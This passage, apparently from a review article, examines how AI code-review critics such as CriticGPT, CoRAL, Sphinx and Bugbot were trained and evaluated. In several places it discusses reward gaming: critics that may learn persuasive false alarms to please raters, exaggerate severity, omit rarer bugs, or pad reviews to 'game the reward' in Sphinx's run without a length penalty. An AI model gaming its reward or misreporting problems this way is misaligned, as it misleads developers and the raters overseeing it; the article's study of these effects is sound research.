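Suppose the search produces three critiques of the list code, with invented scores. The first highlights only the shared list and scores 2.0. The second also reports the faulty `reverse_list` and scores 1.7, because the reward model assigns low confidence to the second comment. The third adds a complaint about the function's name and a false warning that it crashes when n is negative, and scores 0.8 with four highlights. With a modifier of zero, the search selects the first critique. At 0.35 the totals are 2.35, 2.40 and 2.20, so it selects the second, which reports one more real bug. At 0.5 they are 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, so it selects the third, which also includes the nitpick and the false alarm.

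An extra comment is therefore kept if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the modifier. Raising the modifier has much the same effect as lowering the probability threshold for posting a bug claim. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique. The higher settings produced more comprehensive critiques with more nitpicks and false alarms. They used the four-highlight setting for most results, but say they don't know which balance would help raters most.

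The search worked well only with a trained critic. When the team applied the search to ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

### What the raters preferred

OpenAI tested the critics on two sets of code. One contained planted bugs held out from training. The other contained naturally occurring errors, in answers that a contractor had scored low and identified a clear problem in. These errors are more realistic than planted bugs but easier to find, since a person had already found each one.

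For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors (plus or minus about two percentage points, a 69% interval) and in more than 80% of cases on planted bugs. CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs, which people also found harder to catch than natural errors, so the 63% is a better guide to its performance on real mistakes.

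OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives a figure of 63%, but for how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's on natural errors. Since raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones at the same rate, they probably liked ChatGPT's critiques about as much as the human ones, even without any special training.

Training made a larger difference in finding planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes to estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the initial stage of learning from text, to match the trained critic. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs.

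These preference rates can't rule out that the critic had learned to please raters. Contractors from the same pool, following similar instructions, supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so a critic that had learned to write persuasive false alarms would have done well on both. The share of planted bugs caught is harder to fake, and the critics caught many more of these bugs than the unaided contractors did. The authors attribute this mainly to people making fewer comments when working alone, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

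Another result is harder to interpret. The team ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating this much only 6% of the time.

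The critic clearly changed people's minds, but the groups differed in two ways. Contractors in the first group saw an argument against the answer, and they saw only answers the critic had flagged as faulty. Accurate flagging, true criticisms and persuasive false ones would all have raised the 24% figure. Showing contractors deliberately false critiques of sound answers would have helped separate these effects, but the paper reports no such test. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's false alarms.

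### More comments and more false alarms

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and false alarms. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

However, the ratings did not lead to nitpick flooding. Both AI critics produced many more nitpicks and false alarms than people did, but CriticGPT produced substantially fewer than ChatGPT. The raters had instructions to mark such comments down, so this result is to be expected, and it is weak evidence about less careful ratings, such as a thumbs-up from a user given no instructions.

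Reinforcement learning without the search tended to make the critic report fewer problems. Its critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could be less comprehensive on natural errors. The production version of ChatGPT had trained with more data and computing power, which may partly explain why its critiques could be more comprehensive. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural errors.

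But McAleese and colleagues also report that the critic learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. This resembles reporting easy bugs and missing serious ones, although the neglected bugs were not necessarily harder. The researchers did not test whether the reward caused the omissions or whether the critic had seen too few examples.

The published samples also show CriticGPT exaggerating problems. One ChatGPT answer was supposed to allow access only to files inside a folder called `/safedir`, but it checked only that the path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass. It then warned that opening a file in read mode could create vulnerabilities and that printing an error message was a security risk. The authors say it overstated the severity of these other issues. A few samples can't show whether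 training encouraged the exaggeration, but a rater who believed the warnings would have rewarded it.

### Contractors working with the critic

Some contractors wrote their critiques with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own.

Teams of people working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The teams' critiques contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the length modifier.

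Raters did not seem to value this much. On natural errors, they preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, a difference within the margin of error. Either the teams lost as much by deleting useful comments as they gained by deleting false ones, or removing false alarms did little to raise the overall rating. The second possibility would matter for training, because the reward model was trained on that rating.

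### Why a known bug helped

McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed most often on whether a critique had caught the reference bug, which was known in advance. As expected, raters agreed much less often on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or raised a false alarm.

A reference bug also helped raters agree on which of two critiques was better. They often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated answers with no reference bug. They agreed more about critiques of natural errors that came with a written description of the bug, and most about critiques of planted errors.

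The team then trained critics only on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs in a comparison graded by GPT-4 instead of the human raters. The team suspects that disagreement among the raters produced a worse reward model.

That is plausible, but removing the altered code changes other things too. It leaves less training data, and many unaltered answers contain no serious bug, so the critic has fewer chances to learn how to find one. The CriticGPT paper lists the shortage of serious bugs among its reasons for planting them. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the planted bugs but hiding their descriptions from the raters.

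Other researchers later found that experts also disagree about review comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, three experienced developers independently labelled 60 comments by an AI reviewer, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A reward model trained on such labels would partly learn the opinions of whichever developers labelled its data.

### What the tests left out

Both main test sets consisted entirely of code with a known bug, so they can't measure how often CriticGPT would have objected to correct code. The search also forced every critique to begin by quoting a passage and commenting on it. A reviewer built this way would have commented on every change in a real project, even though most changes contain no serious bug.

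*PreciseCoder* (2026), a later study of models that repair code, suggests that this gap matters. It reports that when the reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests, models became more likely to alter code that was already correct. The smallest model left 30.6% of correct programs unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. A different reward raised this to 48.0%, even though none of the training examples contained correct code. Training on faulty code does not necessarily make a model find faults in correct code, but the reward has to discourage it. The CriticGPT tests could not show whether OpenAI's reward did so.

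Planted bugs may also be a poor substitute for real ones. The bugs planted for CriticGPT were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural errors, and the paper describes the two distributions as quite different. By contrast, Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found that models reviewing hardware designs missed far fewer artificial bugs than real ones in the same designs. Those artificial bugs did not come from contractors trying to outwit a critic, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a catch rate on planted bugs can overstate how well a model catches real ones.

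The most direct test of whether critiques improve people's judgements was one experiment by McAleese and colleagues in which the right answer did not depend on anyone's opinion. For difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. A stronger critic might have helped, since this one was an early version without the search, and the team had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution.

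OpenAI also did not test whether critics served the project's larger purpose, which was to improve the ratings that train ChatGPT and so improve ChatGPT's code. Training separate versions of ChatGPT with and without the critic's help would have been too expensive, so the researchers assumed that catching more bugs would produce better ratings and a better model. They note that this could fail if critics introduce consistent biases.

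### Human preferences after CriticGPT

OpenAI did not release the CriticGPT data, and no later study appears to have repeated the whole experiment. Much of the work on code critics in 2025 and 2026 replaced human raters with something cheaper or easier to verify.

In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim. They wanted feedback on faulty code to match what developers prefer, and used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The preferences came from tests and GPT-4 rather than from developers. Feedback counted as "accepted" if the corrected program passed its tests and GPT-4 gave the feedback a high average score on seven qualities, such as conciseness. Most of the evaluation used three beginners' exercises.

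Two hundred developers compared three pieces of feedback at a time and chose the new model's in 54% of cases, against 23% for a model trained with standard DPO. But the new model had learned the preferences much better than it had learned to fix code. It ranked 88% of test pairs in the same order as the labels, compared with 62% for standard DPO, but corrected only 14% of programs on the first attempt, compared with 11%. Two experts who read only the written feedback judged that it found the cause and proposed a workable fix in 66% of a sample, up from 57%. So the feedback did become more accurate, and the gap between the gains in ranking and repair is not by itself evidence of gaming. It does show that a model's agreement with preference labels can reveal little about the quality of its repairs.

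*ACE-RLHF* (2025) is closer in method, since it uses human feedback and PPO to train a tool that gives programming students feedback on their code. In an automated evaluation, it reports accuracy 2–5% higher than methods without reinforcement learning, and similar to or slightly higher than a method that uses AI feedback. This suggests that human ratings added little over AI feedback in that setting. Accuracy also can't show whether critics trained on ratings catch more bugs by making more spurious claims.

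The move away from raters was partly deliberate. *CRScore++* (2025), a paper on training code reviewers, argues that human and AI preferences are subjective and can introduce unintended biases. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided preferences by rewarding a critic when another model used its critique to write a program that passed the tests. They also replaced PPO with GRPO because the value function's estimates of a critique's quality were too noisy. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a critique a reward of one if its verdict on a program matches the known answer and zero otherwise. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) does use pairs of better and worse critiques, but evaluates its critics by whether coding agents solve more tasks with their help.

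Later studies support CriticGPT's finding that reviewers that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more. Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer for whole repositories drew on CriticGPT, found the same trade-off when they varied the reviewer's instructions. They also wrote that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared general-purpose models as reviewers of pull requests. Two of the models that detected more problems, Anthropic's Haiku and DeepSeek's model, also invented more than the most reliable models did. The trade-off therefore isn't specific to training on human ratings. Evidence that planted bugs make those ratings a better reward still comes mainly from OpenAI's own comparison, which GPT-4 graded.

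## Training on computed rewards: similarity, usable edits and checklists

A developer can have a program score reviews instead of paying people to rate them. The program might compare a review with what a human reviewer wrote about the same change, or with what later happened to the code. This costs little enough that the developer can score every review a model writes during training. But the comparison has to be a good guide to what the review should have contained.

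### Imitating comments from public projects

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on comments from GitHub. A widely used dataset holds 176,616 review rounds from public projects in nine programming languages. Each round contains the submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code that addressed it. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a fairly small open model, on 85% of these rounds. It scored the model's comments with BLEU, which measures how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in a reference text. The median score was 7.05 out of 100.

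BLEU can give a good comment a low score. In one of the paper's examples, a human reviewer asks for a declaration to be moved outside a loop. An equally good comment suggests initializing the variable before the "for" block, but the only word the two comments share is "the".

A measure that recognised paraphrases would still have only one comment to compare against. If the human who reviewed the catalogue change had asked only for a docstring, a model that pointed out the wrong time unit would score close to zero, however it phrased the point. Longer reference lists also miss real issues. Zhang and colleagues report that each new pass over the same 50 pull requests found more issues.

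Comments collected from public discussions are also noisy, and training on them can make a model worse. In *CRScore++*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, another open model, on the Python part of the same dataset. The model's comprehensiveness score fell from 0.43 to 0.10. This may be partly because the scoring gave credit for covering a list of topics, while each training example contained only one comment. But the relevance score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.20, and writing fewer comments shouldn't make them less relevant.

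Every round in the dataset includes a comment, so a model trained on it never sees a change that deserves none.

### Similar comments and usable edits

The Canadian and Swiss team built CoRAL by training the fine-tuned CodeLlama model further with PPO. They tried two kinds of reward.

The first reward measures how similar the model's comment is in meaning to the human's. An encoder turns each comment into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

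The second reward is for usable edits. A second CodeLlama model, trained to carry out review comments, reads the submitted code and the new comment, then writes a revision. The reward depends on how close this revision is to the one the human programmer made. The team measured closeness in two ways: with CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, and with the second model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns the real revision a higher probability.

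| Reward used in training | Reward before | Reward after | Median BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | 7.05 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.18 | 0.29 | 7.68 |
| Usable edits, by loss (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 7.31 |
| Usable edits, by CrystalBLEU | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

The size of the change in reward is a poor guide to how much the comments improve. The similarity reward rose by 61% and the loss barely moved, yet the BLEU scores of the models trained on these two rewards did not differ significantly. The CrystalBLEU version of CoRAL did best. OpenAI's o3-mini rated its comments better than the fine-tuned model's in 70% of cases and worse in 25%. The researchers judged 100 pairs, and their judgments matched o3-mini's on 76.

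Both rewards give credit for things other than finding bugs. A model can raise its similarity score by writing about the subjects reviewers usually bring up, whether or not the code has the problem. The similarity reward gives the same credit for matching a human's nitpick as for matching a human's bug report, and none for finding a bug the human missed. Average similarity was only 0.29 even after training, which suggests that most comments made a different point from the human's.

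The reward for usable edits requires comments that someone could act on, which rules out "this code is too complicated". But a request to rename a variable is easier to act on than a warning about a subtle bug, and a question about the design may give the second model nothing to edit. The reward can also penalise a correct finding. If CoRAL reported the catalogue's renaming bug, the second model might add a line that clears the cached copy. The programmer's revision had no such line because nobody had noticed the bug, so the comment would score lower than one that prompted no edit.

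The CrystalBLEU reward was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning. Revised code usually repeats most of the submitted code, so the second model may be able to score well by changing very little. Scoring the revisions it makes when given an empty comment would show how much the comments contribute, but the paper doesn't report this control.

CoRAL subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's output drifts too far from the original model's, because the model might otherwise learn to write meaningless text that scores well. CoRAL does not report a run without the penalty, and none of its measures counts false alarms, nitpicks or missed bugs. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning raised these scores, but not whether it produced any gaming.

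### Tool findings and an AI judge

*CRScore++* replaces the human comment with automated tools and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. The tools are linters, which flag suspicious or untidy code, and detectors of "code smells", such as overlong functions. In the first stage, GPT-4o mini uses the tools' findings to write about 21,000 example reviews for a smaller model to imitate. In the second stage, the smaller model writes 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes. GPT-4o mini scores them for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance, and the smaller model trains with DPO on pairs of reviews whose scores differ by at least two points.

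For the larger of the two models tested, comprehensiveness rose from 0.41 before training to 0.56 after the first stage and 0.69 after the second. The gains carried over to Java and JavaScript, although the training code was all Python. Conciseness rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and then fell to 0.57, even though it was one of the qualities that the preference scores were supposed to reward.

A separate test rated how accurately the reviews used the tools' findings. The second stage lowered this rating for both models in all three languages, though the paper describes accuracy as relatively stable. On Python, the larger model's rating fell from 3.59 to 3.29, which was still above the untrained model's 2.61.

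These scores are consistent with a model that learned to mention more topics at the expense of getting them right. But they are weak evidence of gaming, because GPT-4o mini wrote the examples, scored the preference pairs, listed the topics a good review should cover and judged the final reviews. Any preference it had for long lists of concerns would have affected both the training and the results.

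Even an accurate score of this kind would pay for many nitpicks, and for repeating warnings that a project's own linter already gives.

### From a merged change to a checklist

*Sphinx*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Rochester, takes its references from code instead of comments. The idea is that if a project has merged a change, the merged version is probably good, so a worse version of the same change will differ from it in ways that a reviewer should point out. GPT-4o prepares each training example in four steps:

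1. It reads a merged pull request and writes an instruction describing what the change should do.
2. It follows the instruction to write its own version of the change, starting from the original code.
3. It compares its version with the merged one and writes review comments about the differences. If the two are equivalent and of similar quality, it writes "No comment".
4. It breaks the comments into a checklist, making each item as small as possible.

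During training, the reviewer sees the pull request's description, the original file and GPT-4o's version, but not the merged code. The team began with about 200,000 pull requests and kept only those that changed a single file and met other conditions, which left 41,700 training examples.

The "flaws" in this procedure are whatever GPT-4o did differently from the human programmer. Nobody plants bugs, and many of the differences are not bugs. One example in the paper comes from Feast, an open-source project for managing machine-learning data. Its two checklist items are to use a stricter type for some settings and to add docstrings to them. A reviewer who asked only for the docstrings would cover half the list. The catalogue reviewer's docstring request would also count as much as a report of the renaming bug.

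The example also shows a side effect of imitation. The review by a fine-tuned GPT model repeatedly describes how the "reference version" handles the settings, although the model had no reference version. It picked up the phrase from its training comments, which GPT-4o wrote while comparing two versions. A programmer following this review would be trying to copy code she didn't know about.

After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained two open models with a version of GRPO. The reward is

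$$\gamma \times \text{checklist coverage}$$

where another model, o3-mini, counts how many items the review addresses. The factor $\gamma$ is a length penalty. It equals 1 for a review of reasonable length compared with the reference and shrinks, down to a minimum, as the review gets longer. There is no charge for a false alarm as long as the review stays short enough.

### How Sphinx scores silence and false alarms

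The benchmark has 2,250 changes that the paper calls buggy and 250 clean ones, where the right answer is "No comment". The score is

$$0.9 \times \text{average coverage on buggy changes} + 0.1 \times \text{share of clean changes left alone}$$

A model that never comments covers nothing on the buggy changes and gets every clean one right, so it scores 0.1. A model that covers every checklist item but also comments on every clean change scores 0.9. Despite its higher score, the second model would raise false alarms on most of the changes it reviewed in a project where most changes are clean.

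Nine out of ten changes in the benchmark are buggy, so giving buggy changes a weight of 0.9 produces the plain average over all changes. The researchers say they chose this weight to emphasise the buggy changes, but it adds no emphasis beyond what the choice of cases already gives. With equal weights for buggy and clean changes, the silent model and the one that always comments would both score 0.5.

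The paper reports only a combined score for each model, multiplied by 100, which makes the results hard to interpret. The smaller of the two open models scored 22.50 before training, 24.10 after fine-tuning and 25.73 after reinforcement learning. The final score means it covered about 17% of the checklist items on an average buggy change if it left every clean change alone, or about 29% if it commented on all of them. The 1.63-point gain from reinforcement learning could come from slightly better coverage, or from staying silent on about 41 more of the 250 clean changes.

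The larger open model rose from 25.19 to 28.38 with fine-tuning and to 30.21 with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1, the best model without special training, scored 34.23. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o from 29.40 to 41.12, the highest score, but the team could not train it with GRPO. *Sphinx*'s highest scores therefore come from imitation, and its reward added less than two points to the models that used it.

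### Removing the length penalty

*Sphinx* also trained the smaller model without the length penalty. Its checklist score hardly changed, from 25.73 with the penalty to 25.35 without it. But its BLEU-1 score, which measures the overlap of single words with the reference review, dropped from 11.52 to 3.25. *Sphinx* concludes that the model "learns to game the reward" by writing very long reviews that superficially match the checklist.

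This is one of the few training experiments on code review to report gaming, though the evidence is indirect. The paper does not give the length of the reviews from the run without the penalty. If the number of matching words stayed the same, the reviews would have to be about three and a half times as long to produce such a fall in BLEU-1. Garbled text could also lower the score. Word overlap revealed the problem, although the team had argued elsewhere in the paper that it is a poor measure of review quality.

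The padding was not visible in the checklist score, which was almost the same for the model that apparently padded its reviews and the one that wrote normal reviews. The padding did not raise the benchmark score either, so the run is clearer evidence that the reward failed to discourage long reviews than that long reviews earned higher scores.

The researchers also argue that a checklist is harder to game than the general opinion of an AI judge. For comparison, they trained a model on a judge's opinion, and it scored 25.12, close to the full system's 25.73. They did not measure gaming in that run or count false alarms in any run. They therefore designed the system to resist reward hacking but, except for length, did not test whether it occurred.

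### Paying for a program that works

Some rewards depend on whether a critique helps, regardless of its content. Xie and colleagues trained a critic that reads a programming-contest problem and a proposed solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model uses the critique to revise the solution. The critic's reward is one if the revision passes all the tests and zero otherwise.

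The team trained the critic in two stages on 18,820 problems. In the first, the critic wrote critiques with access to test results, and the team then fine-tuned it to produce similar critiques without that access. The second stage used GRPO with the reward for a working revision. The team tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of hard problems. The table gives the results as percentages of all solutions.

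| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The last column measures the harm a critic does to code that was already correct. Only 7.88% of the solutions were correct to begin with, so the fine-tuned critic caused the second model to break more than a third of those. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to about a tenth. That makes sense, since the critic loses its reward when a false alarm leads the second model to break a working program. By contrast, neither CoRAL's rewards nor *Sphinx*'s depend on whether the code still works.

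The trained critic could not run the code, but it matched an untrained critic that could see the test results, with both reaching 11.76%. Four more rounds of critique and revision raised the trained critic's result to 16.24%, with no increase in broken solutions.

The benefit was much smaller when most of the code was already correct, as it is in most pull requests. On an easier set of problems, the second model solved 77.83% by itself and 78.84% with one critique from the trained critic. With GPT-4o as the critic, the second model broke slightly more solutions than it fixed, and after five rounds its success rate fell to 74.60%.

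Poor critiques can still earn this reward. "Start again" earns the full reward whenever the second attempt happens to pass, and in the first stage the team encouraged the critic to say this about solutions that failed completely. Much of this luck should average out because GRPO compares several critiques of the same solution. The critic could also write out the whole program for the other model to copy and earn as much as it would for explaining the bug. Xie and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

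A critic may also learn what works for the particular model that revises the code. This critic was trained with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser. When GPT-4o revised the code instead, the trained critic helped more than an untrained one on CodeContests and the easier set, but less on LiveCodeBench, a third set of problems.

The reward also did little to improve the critic's verdicts. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones, averaged over the two groups, from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning added only half a point. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues also trained a critic alongside a model that revises its answers, but they rewarded the critic's two skills in separate stages. The critic first earns rewards for correct judgements, then for improving the other model's answers, with an added term in the training objective meant to stop its judgement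 from getting worse. They report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

The main obstacle to using this reward for code review is the lack of suitable tests. Programming contests come with tests that determine whether a solution is correct. In an ordinary project, a test that could show whether the author had fixed the renaming bug would probably have caught the bug before anyone reviewed the change. Comments that make working code easier to understand also earn no reward.

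### Paying for the right verdict

When tests are available during training, a developer can reward the model directly for a correct verdict. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from two to five candidate solutions to the same problem. The model reads the programs without running them and gets a reward of one for the right choice and zero for a wrong one.

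They varied the length of the lists to discourage guessing. Their test sets contain equal numbers of lists of each length, so random guessing would be right about 32% of the time, compared with 50% if every list had two programs. This partly addresses the problem Wang and colleagues found, that models chose the better of two answers for bad reasons.

They trained models of three sizes on 50,000 lists in which each wrong program failed at least half its tests. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88% of the time on new problems of the same kind. When the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their tests, its accuracy fell to 67%. The smallest model scored 50% on the easier lists and 41% on the harder ones, the latter only nine points better than guessing.

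Bugs that affect only a few cases are often the ones that reach users, so a model with this gap resembles a reviewer that reports easy bugs and misses serious ones. But the gap may simply be there because the model trained only on easy comparisons. The experiment doesn't show that the reward discouraged it from looking for harder bugs.

In another test, Venkatkrishna and colleagues added misleading comments to the code. For example, they labelled some wrong programs as the official solution and some correct ones as containing an error. These comments reduced the largest model's accuracy from 73% to 58% when it had been trained with a reasoning limit of about 4,000 tokens, but only from 88% to 84% when the limit was about 16,000. In a real diff, the author writes the comments, so a reviewer that relies on them is easier to fool.

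More elaborate rewards did not work better. The team tried four designs on the medium-sized model and tested them all on pairs of programs. Training the model to choose the correct program from lists of varying length gave 80% accuracy. When the model instead had to score each program in the list out of ten, with a bonus for giving the correct one full marks, it reached 77%.

*Aletheia* differs from code review mainly in telling the model that exactly one of the programs is correct. The model has to choose one and reject the others, so it can't approve everything. A reviewer of a pull request usually sees a single version, with no such guarantee, and has to decide whether it is good enough. Learning to rank programs doesn't necessarily teach a model to make that decision.

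*Critique-Coder* rewards a model for its verdicts on single programs, but aims to improve the model's own coding. Mixing these critique exercises with ordinary training on programming problems raised the model's score on a coding test by 2.4 points over ordinary training alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than ordinary training. A better coding score is weak evidence of how many bugs the model would report in someone else's work.

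Developers may also use models that judge code to train models that write it, and any weakness in the judge then affects the writer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their models may give high scores to incorrect programs, but they did not train a code-writing model against them to find out. Zhang and colleagues argue that how people measure code review matters for the same reason, since a flawed measure also corrupts the rewards for code generation.

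### Checking a comment by repairing the code

A reward for a whole program's correctness does not show which review comment was right. *CIVER* (2026) trains a verifier to score individual review findings against the code, then edits the code to see whether the score changes. Repairing the reported problem should change the score a lot, while an unrelated edit should hardly affect it.

In the catalogue example, the finding is that the cache expects milliseconds but receives seconds. Correcting the unit should change the verifier's score sharply, while renaming a variable should leave it about the same. A verifier that had only learned to give confident wording a high score would give the same score each time, because the comment's wording doesn't change.

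On pairs of defective and repaired code, the verifier identified the defective version 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system leaves the reviewer unchanged, so it has not yet shown what a reviewer would learn from such a verifier's rewards.

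## Reviewers tuned on developers' responses in live products

Once a reviewer is in daily use, programmers respond to its comments by fixing their code, arguing or doing nothing. The company that runs the reviewer can train the model on these responses, or compare versions of the product and keep whichever gets the better response. It can also leave the model unchanged and use the responses to filter the model's comments or write new instructions for it.

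Cursor, which sells a programming tool and a reviewer called Bugbot, describes writing instructions and choosing between versions. Atlassian, which runs the code-hosting service Bitbucket, trains a small model to filter a larger model's comments. OpenAI trained the weights of its Codex reviewer specifically for code review, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say what the reward was. In her talk, Trębacz called developers' responses an opportunity for extra training signals, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has trained on them.

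### How Bugbot counts a fixed bug

At first Cursor had no measure of Bugbot's quality. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, writes that the team polled its own engineers and adopted whichever configuration seemed to raise fewer false alarms. The version it launched used a fixed sequence of steps:

1. Eight passes read the diff in parallel, each in a different random order, which nudged the model towards different lines of reasoning.
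2. The system grouped similar reports and dropped any bug that only one pass had found.
3. It merged each group into one description and removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings and documentation errors.
4. A second model looked for false alarms among the remaining reports, and the system removed any that repeated earlier comments.

Kaplan calls the second step majority voting, although agreement between two of the eight passes was apparently enough, and counts it among the most effective early improvements. The vote probably discards more hard bugs than easy ones. Suppose the passes are independent. If each has a 50% chance of noticing a bug, at least two will notice it 96% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, at least one will notice it 57% of the time but at least two only 19% of the time, so the vote discards two-thirds of the hard bugs the passes found.

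Cursor then devised its resolution rate. When a programmer merges a pull request, a language model judges which of the reported bugs the author fixed in the final code. Cursor checked examples with the programmers who wrote its own pull requests and found that the model had classified nearly all of the examples correctly. In the catalogue review, Bugbot would get credit for the unit error and none for the crash warning.

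The team judged about 40 major experiments by this rate and by results on BugBench, a collection of real diffs with bugs marked by people. Many changes made the numbers worse. The largest gains came in autumn 2025, when Cursor replaced the fixed steps with an agent that calls tools and decides where to look further. The agent was too cautious at first, so Cursor rewrote its instructions to make it investigate every suspicious pattern and lean towards reporting. Caution tends to raise the resolution rate, so a team that looked only at that rate would have had little reason to make this change.

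Between July 2025 and January 2026, Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the average number of bugs it reported per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Resolved bugs therefore rose from about 0.21 to 0.49 per run, and unresolved ones only from 0.19 to 0.21. Because Bugbot reported more bugs, withholding uncertain ones can't by itself explain the higher rate, but it may still have favoured easy ones. BugBench scores could show whether it found a larger share of known bugs, but Kaplan doesn't give them.

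The rate reached 76% in February 2026 and 78% in April, although the April figure covers only public repositories. Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper, and finds 10% more*, a changelog entry from June 2026, gives an increase from 0.56 to 0.62 reported bugs per review, but both numbers are below January's 0.7. If Cursor counted the same way each time, Bugbot was reporting fewer bugs per review in June than in January. This could be because Bugbot became more selective or because pull requests got smaller.

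Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) credit part of the June improvement to Composer 2.5, a Cursor-trained model that now powers Bugbot. They don't say whether its training used developers' responses to Bugbot.

### Rules learned from reactions and replies

According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, until April 2026 Cursor improved Bugbot only by testing changes and shipping those that raised the resolution rate. Bugbot now also learns rules from feedback on past pull requests. A downvote indicates that a comment wasn't useful, a reply may explain what was wrong with it, and a human reviewer's comment may point out a problem that Bugbot missed.

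Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules and evaluates them on new pull requests. When a candidate gathers enough support, Bugbot activates it by adding it to the model's instructions for future reviews. Bugbot can disable an active rule that keeps getting negative signals, and users can edit or delete rules themselves. By April, users had turned on learning for more than 110,000 repositories, and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, most of those repositories had none.

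A rule that Bugbot learns from one case can be wrong in another. Suppose the catalogue programmer downvotes the crash warning and replies that the page already handles missing products. Bugbot might learn not to warn about missing products in that project. Six months later, someone calls the lookup function from a new page that lacks the check, and Bugbot doesn't warn about a real crash. Nobody can downvote a comment that Bugbot didn't post, so the rule gets no negative signal unless a human reviewer notices the crash. This example is inferred from Bugbot's design, and Zhao reports no such failure.

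### OpenAI's choice of precision

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming and specifically to find critical flaws when reviewing code. The reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with its diff, follows dependencies through the repository, and runs code and tests.

Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to run code, without training it further for review. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it had with the diff alone. Training specifically for review improved the results further. OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision because programmers bypass a noisy reviewer, which makes its recall irrelevant.

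To evaluate GPT-5-Codex after training, OpenAI had experienced engineers rate review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. The engineers found its comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's. GPT-5 identified many high-impact problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer that uses OpenAI's models, reports figures for a similar comparison. Its reviewer made about 32% fewer comments with GPT-5-Codex than with GPT-5, and precision per comment was about 35% higher. This implies about 8% fewer useful comments (0.68 × 1.35 ≈ 0.92), a small loss given that developers have about a third fewer comments to read. On a set of 25 hard cases, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% and GPT-5 passed 60%, which would be a difference of one case.

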